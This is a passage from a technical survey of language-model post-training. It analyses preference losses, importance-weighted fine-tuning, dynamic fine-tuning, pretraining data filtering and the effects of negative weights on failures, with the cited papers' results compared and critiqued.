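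KTO removes the coupling. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, it reached 14.9% with Mistral, while DPO reached 20.6%. KTO also uses a different weighting rule, so this gap doesn't show that coupling helps.

The reference model is already part of the pair weight, so once the weights match, its only remaining role is as the starting point for training. A reasonably good reference model seems replaceable as a source of weights. SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model, scored 21.5% in the same comparison. This doesn't extend to a bad reference model, as shown by the experiment that spoiled one by training it on rejected responses.

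The choice of training pairs had the largest effect. With DPO's loss unchanged, switching from other models' responses to the mixed data raised the win rate by 17 points for Mistral and 16 for Llama, about three to five times what WPO's weights added on the original pairs. Zhou and colleagues also changed the judge, using GPT-4 Turbo to score the new responses, so they did not isolate the effect of who wrote them. On this evidence, the weights view describes the differences between preference losses well but explains much less of the difference between preference-trained models.

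## Whether filtering and importance weighting can stand in for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is slow because the policy has to keep generating new responses. Supervised training on a fixed set of good responses takes much less compute. If training methods differ mainly in how they weight examples, training on a fixed set with the right example weights should achieve most of what reinforcement learning does.

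### Supervised training as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start with responses that some source wrote with probabilities $q(y\mid x)$. A filter keeps the successful ones, so the reward $r$ is 1 for a response that it keeps and 0 for one that it discards. An importance weight turns the policy's expected reward into an average over the source's responses:

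$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, $u\ge 1+\log u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Putting the ratio in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[r(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

The last average is the log-probability of the responses that passed the filter, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises. Supervised training on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is exact when the policy matches the source and gets looser as the two diverge. When the policy is ten times as likely as the source to write a response, the true ratio is 10, but the bound replaces it with only 3.3.

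This much comes from the older work on reward-weighted regression. To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg bring in a slightly outdated copy of the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{lag}}$, and apply the same inequality to $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{lag}}$:

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{lag}}(y)}{q(y)}\,r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

This is supervised training with an importance weight on each response. Bringing the copy up to date makes the bound exact again, and the bound's gradient is then the policy gradient, estimated from stored responses.

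They illustrate the difference with two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right lever always pays out. The source pulled each equally often, so the successes contain twice as many right pulls as left ones, and supervised training on them produces a policy that pulls the right lever only two thirds of the time. The table continues their example, assuming the policy fits the weighted data completely before each update of the copy.

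| Policy | Pulls the right lever | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | 50% | 0.75 |
| Supervised training on successes | 67% | 0.83 |
| After one update of the weights | 80% | 0.90 |
| After two updates | 89% | 0.94 |
| After five updates | 98% | 0.99 |

This information comes from knowing $q$, although Qin and Springenberg describe it as recovered from the discarded failures. If both levers always paid and the source had pulled the right-hand one twice as often, the successes would look the same, and there would be no reason to prefer either lever. Without the source's probabilities, the weights can't distinguish a better response from a more common one.

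### The algorithm and its scores

The paper's algorithm, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), draws a batch from the filtered data and divides each token's probability under the lagged copy by its probability under the model that stands in for the source. It limits or shrinks these ratios, combines them into one weight per response, takes a weighted supervised training step, and periodically updates the copy.

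For language models, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1.1K, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen reasoning traces. They kept token ratios between 0.2 and 1.8 and damped the result by a factor of ten. The printed formula applies those limits to the logarithm of the ratio, which would give a 10,000-token trace a weight of at least $e^{200}$, so they presumably meant the ratio itself. The comparison model, s1.1, had ordinary supervised training on the same traces. Its developers also raised its scores by inserting the word "Wait" to make it reason for longer. The scores for the first part of the 2025 AIME come from Qin and Springenberg's model card.

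| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025, part I | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | not given | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1.1 | 56.7% | not given | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| s1.1 with "Wait" | 56.7% | 60.0% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 53.3% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

iw-SFT's ten-point lead over s1.1 on AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, it solved one fewer than s1.1 out of 15. Over all 45 problems, iw-SFT solved 28 and s1.1 solved 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

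These runs also depart from the theory. Qin and Springenberg attribute the traces to Google's Gemini Flash, but they could not get its probabilities, so they used those of their own starting model instead. The weight therefore measures how much training has already raised a trace's probability, and it is larger for traces that are easy for the model to learn. Because each question has only one trace, the weighting cannot favour one answer to a question over another.

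Their robot-control experiments are closer to the theory, because they estimated the source by first fitting a model to all the data. The filter kept the top 10% of recorded attempts. A graded version added a second copy of the top 5% and a third copy of the top 2%. On three simulated walking tasks with data of mixed quality, the average score was 57.6 with the plain filter, 63.5 with the extra copies, and 67.2 with both the extra copies and importance weights. The best reinforcement learning algorithm for fixed data in their comparison averaged 72.6, so the copies and weights together closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain filter and reinforcement learning. They tuned the importance-weighted runs separately for each task, which may account for some of the gain. When the data came from expert controllers, weighting made little difference because nearly every example was good.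 All three versions averaged about 104, and the same reinforcement learning algorithm averaged 102.

### Why importance weights are hard to use

A few large weights can waste most of a dataset. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 100 examples has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 149 and their squares to 2,599, so the effective sample size $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $149^2/2{,}599$, or about 8.5. For a hard filter, the same formula gives the number of examples kept. By this measure, the weighted dataset is no more precise than a filtered one that keeps 9 of the 100 examples.

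Long responses make such weights hard to avoid. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a response's importance weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. Small differences therefore compound. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that most ratios are within about 10% of one another. If the sum of the log-ratios follows a bell curve, the effective sample size for responses of $T$ tokens is a fraction $e^{-0.01T}$ of the dataset. That fraction is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500, so 10,000 responses of 500 tokens count as about 67. At 1,000 tokens, one or two responses would usually dominate the dataset.

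Clipping the weight of 50 to 5 raises the effective sample size from 8.5 to 87, and the average varies much less from one sample to the next. But it also cuts the heavy example's share of the total weight from 34% to 5%. If 34% was correct, the average is now biased, and collecting more data won't fix it. Clipping is a good tradeoff when the dataset is small or when the large weights are unreliable, as they are when another model is used in place of the source.

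Even exact importance weights can make learning slow. A good response that the policy rarely produces gets a weight near zero, although it may be the response the policy most needs to learn. Le Roux and colleagues therefore weight successful responses by reward alone, as in supervised training, and use truncated importance weights only for failures. Qin and Springenberg, in contrast, apply importance weights to successes.

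### Cancelling the hidden weight

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) takes Qin and Springenberg's approach to unlikely responses further. Supervised training is equivalent to a policy gradient with a hidden weight of $1/\pi_\theta$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* that this weight causes unstable training and overfitting. DFT cancels it by multiplying each token's gradient by the token's current probability. Because $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT maximises the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its log-probability.

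DFT's weight is also an importance weight with the source's probability set to one. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) describes that substitution as common practice when the expert's probabilities are unknown. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues mixed expert data weighted this way into reinforcement learning, the policy quickly became overconfident and stopped exploring. They proposed a weight of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, to reduce the push on tokens that are already likely. The table shows how strongly one update pushes up a demonstrated token's softmax score under each rule.

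| Rule | Weight | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $1$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| DFT | $p$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |

DFT gives almost no weight to tokens that the policy assigns very low probability. Wu and colleagues trained five models on the same 100,000 worked math solutions, and DFT beat supervised fine-tuning on all five. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five benchmarks before training, 18.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% after DFT. When trained on a second dataset, with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after DFT. Changing the weights added 9 to 14 points and changing the data added 7 to 11, although the runs on the second dataset also lasted three times as many epochs.

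Another experiment compared DFT directly with reinforcement learning. The same model wrote four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and only the answers that passed a correctness check were kept. Ordinary supervised training on these answers, which is offline rejection sampling, reached 24.0%. DFT on the same answers reached 35.4%, compared with 28.7% for PPO and 32.0% for GRPO. This suggests that reweighting a fixed dataset can more than make up for the lack of fresh samples.

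However, some of DFT's gain may come from a sharper distribution rather than better reasoning. DFT makes likely tokens even more likely, and Wu and colleagues tested every model by sampling at a temperature of 1, which lowers the scores of models that spread their probability widely. Repeating the comparison with each model's single most likely answer would help show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

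The derivation doesn't explain the result either. It weights a whole response by its probability, but only the token-level version worked. The whole-response version scored 15.8%, no better than the untrained model, because the weights were vanishingly small.

DFT's success also seems to contradict the results for MaxRL, where maximising the logarithm of the pass rate worked better than maximising the pass rate itself. The results may differ because any solution to a problem that the policy rarely solves is valuable, whereas an unlikely token in a demonstration is often just another writer's phrasing. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT left with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

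If so, DFT should fail when the unlikely tokens carry the content, as it did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Supervised training raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. When a model hasn't learned a fact, it gives the right name a low probability, so DFT hardly trains the model on that name.

### An anchor against drift

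DFT's weights also change as the policy does. A token that becomes likelier gets more weight, which makes it likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a KL penalty to stop this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\lambda$ was 0.05 in the main runs. The table gives average accuracy on three medical and five math benchmarks after training on 10,000 examples.

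| Training | Llama 2 7B, medicine | Qwen2.5 7B, math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with the KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| DFT with the KL penalty | 42.0% | 28.8% |

In math, the new weights produced nearly all of the improvement. In medicine, neither the weights nor the penalty helped alone, but together they added more than ten points. On the medical questions, anchored fine-tuning matched DAPO, which reached 42.3%, while GRPO reached 32.5%. Anchored fine-tuning took 0.65 hours, compared with 21.6 for DAPO.

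Zhu and colleagues report two medical averages for DFT on this model, 29.2% and 26.0%, and two for iw-SFT, 36.3% and 33.0%, so a difference of three points means little. In another run, supervised fine-tuning cut a 72-billion-parameter model from 72.9% to 33.8%, which suggests a badly configured baseline. With Qwen2.5 7B, which began at 65.3%, anchored fine-tuning gained less than a point, and its main benefit was avoiding the drop to 45.7% that DFT caused.

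They also claim to prove that DFT always gives a tighter bound on expected reward than supervised training does, unless every demonstration is equally likely. But the proof compares the two bounds without their constants, which differ. Suppose the source gives two successful responses probabilities of 30% and 20% and otherwise fails, and the policy starts as a copy of the source. The policy's expected reward and the supervised bound are both 0.50, while DFT's bound, with its constant restored, is 0.29. The case for DFT therefore depends on the experiments.

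*PriFT* (2026) deals with drift differently, by calculating the token weights from the frozen pretrained model. The token weights then stay fixed during training, which breaks the feedback loop. This improved results across several weighting rules.

### Filtering the pretraining data

All these methods start from a model already pretrained on web text, but filtering can also be applied during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using text scores at that stage. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, leaks of personal information or badly formatted code, and an automatic scorer rated the text in each case.

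Four of the methods change the weights. Filtering gives low-scoring documents a weight of zero, and unlikelihood training gives low-scoring text a negative weight. The other two are older methods, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression, the latter applied to each token. The fifth method, conditional training, gives all text the same weight but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage. The user then prompts the trained model with the "good" marker.

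Conditional training gave the best trade-off between safety and ability, or was among the best, on all three tasks. It cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, and it worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. This is hard to explain if training methods differ mainly in how they weight examples, because conditional training weights them equally and puts the judge's information in the prompt. One can still write its update as a weighted gradient, but the weights no longer carry that information. A model trained this way learns what bad text looks like and learns not to write it when given the "good" marker, whereas filtering out the bad text prevents the model from learning either.

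Later work has mostly used filtering to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filters took less than 1% of the training compute. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering does not protect a model that can search for documents.

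*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a more modest effect. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on questions about them from 33.7% to 30.8%, on a test where guessing would score 25%. This cut the model's margin above chance by 33%. Even without filtering, the model scored close to chance and had little knowledge to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

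In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. This removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents and harmed other abilities less. Filtering also became more effective with scale. Their largest filtered models did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the text but have zero weight in the loss. The model can still use these tokens to predict later ones, so giving a token zero weight is different from deleting it.

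### When to discard an example and when to weight it

Hard filtering works better than down-weighting when even a little exposure does harm. A model still learns something each time it sees a dangerous protocol with a weight of 0.1, and a web-scale dataset may contain thousands of versions. Filtering also saves the compute that a low-weighted example would use, and it needs only a reliable boundary rather than a precise score. A filter can still miss traits that a model picks up from harmless-looking text, as a later section discusses.

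Graded weights have the advantage when quality varies by degrees and good examples are scarce, as in the walking tasks. Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a robot policy for a simulated kitchen on a small set of the best attempts. The policy scored 45.6 with equal weights and 58.2 with extra copies of the better attempts. Importance weights added another 3.6 points, less than the variation between runs, so most of the gain came from repeating good examples.

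Filtering also discards useful data when bad examples help a model recognise what it should avoid. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic posts from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data of a one-billion-parameter model. The model became more toxic at first, but its toxicity was easier to locate in its internal representations. After the researchers suppressed it there, the model was less toxic than one trained on cleaner text, for the same loss of ability.

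Filtering can also be weaker than adding good examples, which it cannot supply. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how much text about AI behaviour their 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on. Adding many synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of misaligned choices on their test from 45% to 9%. Filtering out discussion of AI helped much less.

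## Whether failures must be given negative weight

Filtering and rejection sampling give a failed response a weight of zero. Policy gradients and preference losses usually give it a negative weight, so each update makes it less likely. Changing a weight from 0 to −1 can make a qualitative difference to training, even though the numerical change is no larger than from 1 to 0.

### Why a minus sign can matter so much

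A log-probability is never above zero, so neither is a sum of log-probabilities with positive weights. Training on successes alone therefore maximizes an objective with an upper bound, and the policy changes less as it approaches the best fit. A failure with weight −1 adds the term $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which has no upper bound. The term is 4.6 when the failure has a probability of 1%, 13.8 at one in a million and 27.6 at one in a trillion. Training can keep increasing it long after the policy has stopped producing the failure.

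The updates that push down failures do not fade, either. In a softmax policy, the log-probability of a response changes with the response's own score at a rate of $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the response's probability. This rate falls to zero as a success becomes certain, but it rises to one as a failure's probability approaches zero, so the push against a failure is strongest when the policy already almost never produces it.

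Whether this causes trouble depends on where the failures come from. If they are sampled from the current policy, a failure with a probability of one in a million rarely appears, so its effective weight is close to zero. If they come from a stored dataset, the same failure appears just as often however unlikely it has become under the current policy.

With fresh samples, the sign of a weight is also partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the average update unchanged, so weights of 1 for successes and 0 for failures have the same average effect as weights of 0 and −1. Any benefit from negative weights must then come from lower noise or from samples that are not fully fresh.

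### Tapering the weight on stored failures

Le Roux and colleagues designed tapered off-policy REINFORCE for stored samples. With rewards of +1 and −1, every success keeps a weight of one, while a failure gets

$$w(y)=-\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},\,1\right)$$

where $q$ is the model that wrote the response. Once the policy is ten times less likely than $q$ to write a failure, that failure's weight is −0.1. At a thousand times less likely, it is −0.001. In the objective, the taper replaces $-q\log\pi_\theta$ with $-\pi_\theta$ for such failures, which cannot rise above zero. They also prove that the weight has to be able to fall all the way to zero. Any fixed minimum, however small, leaves the objective without a ceiling.

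In a test of this, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and was then trained on them for one pass. Plain REINFORCE, with untapered weights of +1 and −1, improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's responses no longer contained an answer in the required format. PPO stopped improving because clipping removed most of the samples from training. DPO did better than both, and the tapered method did best. Training on the successes alone was stable but reached a substantially lower accuracy than the tapered method.

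In off-policy training, the baseline also changes what the policy learns. With a baseline of $c$, a success gets a weight of $1-c$ and a failure gets $-(1+c)$ before tapering. Filtering out failures is the extreme case $c=-1$, where they get zero weight. Accuracy was highest when successes carried 10% to 20% of the total absolute weight, and it fell markedly when they carried more than half. If half the solutions in a dataset are correct, the best range corresponds to weights of about 0.2 to 0.4 for successes and −1.8 to −1.6 for failures.

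In another experiment, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, GSM8K accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they drew solutions at random. This worked less well in early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where the model had few correct solutions.

DPO's sigmoid weight is a taper of another kind, which depends on the margin between the two responses instead of the failure's own probability.

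### Where the removed probability goes

Lowering one response's probability has to raise others. In a softmax policy, an update with weight −1 on a response raises every other response's score in proportion to that other response's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. The table applies these updates to the toy policy from the first section, again with a learning rate of 1.

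| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One push against A | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| One push against C | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Five pushes against C | 98% | 2% | under 0.01% |

C had only 10 points of probability to lose, but A gained 38. The other 28 came from B, which nobody had judged. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. Penalising an unlikely response concentrates probability on whatever the policy already favoured, whereas penalising the favourite spreads probability out. Fresh samples from the policy are mostly responses it already gives high probability, so penalising them tends to spread probability out. Penalising responses from another model can easily concentrate it.

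Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why long DPO runs on off-policy data make even the chosen responses less likely. This can't happen in the toy policy, because the chosen response's upward push offsets the squeeze. In longer responses, the two pushes act together only at the first token where the responses differ. After that, the rejected response continues from text that the chosen one doesn't contain, so only the downward push acts there. Because the network uses the same parameters in every context, that push can also make the chosen response less likely.

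*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks correctly. DPO gives such pairs a small weight, but often not one small enough to prevent squeezing. The problem extends beyond preference losses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that negative gradients also occur in GRPO and in methods that make a model forget unwanted knowledge.

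### When the preferred response falls too

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the chosen response's probability. It is harmless if the probability shifts to a response that means the same thing. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" gained.

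This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible token by how well the token's own list matches it. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's. Suppose each list has just one number, on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so the hidden state moves towards agreement. A move of +1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The model now ranks "No" higher relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but it is also more likely to say "Yes".

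The more alike the two responses are, the more of this there is. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure likeness with a score calculated from the hidden states $h$ at each token:

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

A pair's similarity score is high when its chosen and rejected responses produce similar hidden states, after a correction for the size of the chosen response's hidden states. In the most worrying experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses. Removing a pair gives it zero weight, which in this experiment was safer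 than using it to lower the probability of its rejected response.

This is in tension with work on reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. But near misses are likely to resemble correct solutions, so a developer who collects them for DPO may be collecting the pairs that cause the most displacement.

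### Training on failures alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) splits reinforcement learning into training only on the policy's correct answers, with weight +1, and training only on its wrong answers, with weight −1. A third version, Weighted-REINFORCE, uses both but cuts the weight on correct answers to 0.1. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

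| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer came within a point of GRPO on single attempts at MATH. It also kept the variety of the starting model, while training on correct answers alone cost nearly six points at pass@256. (The AIME figures at pass@256 rest on 30 problems, so ten points there is three problems.)

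Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same softmax formula that produces squeezing. When the policy loses probability on a wrong token, the alternatives gain in proportion to the probability they already had. Zhu and colleagues see this as a strength because it uses the model's existing knowledge. The redistribution can do harm, as it does in squeezing, but it helps when the best remaining option is a good one, which is more likely in a model that already knows a lot of math. Qwen3-4B, the second model they tested, is a clear example. It can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, but they trained it with that mode off. Training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Training on correct answers alone did not improve it.

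These results are puzzling, however, because with fresh samples the two versions have exactly the same average gradient. The first raises the total probability of correct answers and the second lowers the total probability of wrong ones, which is the same change because the two totals sum to one.

The difference must therefore come from individual updates. Suppose that B and C are both correct in the toy policy. An update on a sampled B takes probability from C as well as from A, so over many updates, whichever correct answer happens to be sampled more often gains probability over the other. An update against A raises both B and C, so chance doesn't favour either one. Training on correct answers also continues after the policy has solved a problem. These extra updates average to zero, but each one still favours the solution sampled. Zhu and colleagues also took four updates from each batch,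 so some of their samples came from an earlier version of the policy.

With negative weights alone, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, but with Weighted-REINFORCE it did not. At a pass rate of 63%, correct answers carry about 15% of the total weight in Weighted-REINFORCE, which is within the range that worked best for Le Roux and colleagues. Both models came from the Qwen family, which limits these findings. Heckel and colleagues avoided Qwen models for their own MATH experiment because earlier work had found that these models improve on MATH even with random rewards.

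### A task in which every step can be checked

It is hard to tell whether a correct answer to an ordinary math problem came from sound reasoning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore built a task in which a program can check every step. The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters and rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. If a rule expands b into dff, dff can also contract back to b. They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions, so they knew exactly what its training data contained.

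They then gave the model long strings to contract to a target letter within 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended in the target letter, even if some steps broke the rules. The easiest problems fit within the limit if the model applies one rule at a time. Each further level of difficulty needs one more step than the limit allows, so the model has to find shortcuts. A valid shortcut merges several contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae can go straight to a. An invalid shortcut is a step that no combination of the rules permits.

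Before this training stage, the model solved few of the 80 test problems even with 1,024 attempts at each.

| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at pass@1024, out of 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained one copy of a model with GRPO and another with rejection sampling, using the same prompts, group size of four and KL penalty. Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off. GRPO was slower but kept improving, and within 16 attempts it solved problems at the levels where the starting model had failed in 1,024 attempts. GRPO's lead was largest on the hardest problems.

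Rejection sampling fell behind GRPO even though it explored enough to produce plenty of shortcuts. Most of them were invalid, and the invalid share stayed high throughout training. GRPO found more valid shortcuts, reused them on later problems and kept the number of invalid ones low.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to simplify logic circuits under a similar length limit. At four levels of difficulty beyond the limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, and a check of every step in its solutions found no errors. The starting model rarely solved such circuits in 1,024 attempts. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can build valid shortcuts in a pretrained model, but they don't show whether negative weights are necessary, because the comparison did not include rejection sampling.

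### Which steps GRPO strengthens

Abdulsalam and colleagues derive a simple rule for what GRPO does to any feature of a response, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt succeed. GRPO gives each success a weight of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Let $f_s$ be the share of the successes that contain the feature and $f_u$ the share of the failures that do. Adding up the weights on all the responses that contain it gives

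$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\;(f_s-f_u)$$

The factor in front is positive, so the sign of the change depends on the bracket. GRPO strengthens a feature that is more common among successes than among failures on the same prompt, and weakens one that is less common among successes.

Suppose that in the earlier batch of eight answers with two successes, a bad step appears in one success and five of the six failures. The weights on the answers containing it sum to $1.73-5\times0.58$, or about −1.15, so GRPO suppresses the step. Filtering discards the failures and trains the model to imitate both successes, including the one with the bad step.

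However, copying a step does not always make it more common. The policy used this step in six of its eight answers (75%), so fitting a set in which it appears half the time would reduce its use, although less reliably than GRPO does. The softmax has part of the effect of a negative weight, because raising the probability of some answers lowers that of the rest. Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that rejection sampling follows the policy gradient with unlimited fresh samples and very small updates, so GRPO's advantage must come from small groups and repeated updates. If one answer in a group of four succeeds and all four contain a bad step, GRPO's weights on that step cancel, while filtering still trains on it.

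The sampling settings may also have put rejection sampling at a disadvantage. Both methods sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and only from the five most likely tokens. Training on such samples makes likely tokens more likely, even when all four answers to a prompt are correct. GRPO avoids this effect on those prompts because it gives them zero weight. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 1, sampling from all tokens, would show how much of the plateau is due to these settings.

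### Evidence that failures add little

Rejection sampling did much better in another comparison. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a large collection of math problems, with four answers per problem, and tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
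|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling with importance ratios and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, without all-correct and all-wrong prompts | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Rejection sampling with importance ratios and clipping came within a point of GRPO on both models, although it never trained on a failure. On the Llama model, even plain rejection sampling beat REINFORCE with negative rewards.

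Failures still had some value later in training. Rejection sampling learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, but its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell quickly, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues partly fixed this without using failures by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which let unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability. Entropy stayed steadier and later results improved, so negative weights are not the only way to preserve variety.

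Xiong and colleagues added GRPO's features to REINFORCE one at a time on the Llama model to find out why GRPO did better. The biggest gain in training reward came from dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong. Dropping prompts with four correct answers helped little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main strength is dropping prompts with no correct answer.

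One of their own runs, in which they subtracted each prompt's mean reward, is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If all four answers get −1, the mean is −1 and every weight becomes zero, so this run also ignored prompts whose answers were all wrong. Yet its reward did not improve, and the policy drifted further from its starting point. Something else must have mattered too, possibly the size of the updates.

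### Prompts with no correct answer

There is a good reason why such prompts might do harm. In the notation used earlier for hard and easy prompts, $p\,g_++(1-p)\,g_-=0$, where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Pushing down a group of failures therefore moves the policy, on average, along

$$-g_-=\frac{p}{1-p}\,g_+$$

At a pass rate of 20%, the average push from a failure with negative weight is a quarter of the push from a correct answer with a positive weight of the same size. At 1%, it is about a hundredth, but the noise does not shrink. If the policy never solves the problem, only noise is left, because knowing which answers failed is not enough to identify one that would succeed.

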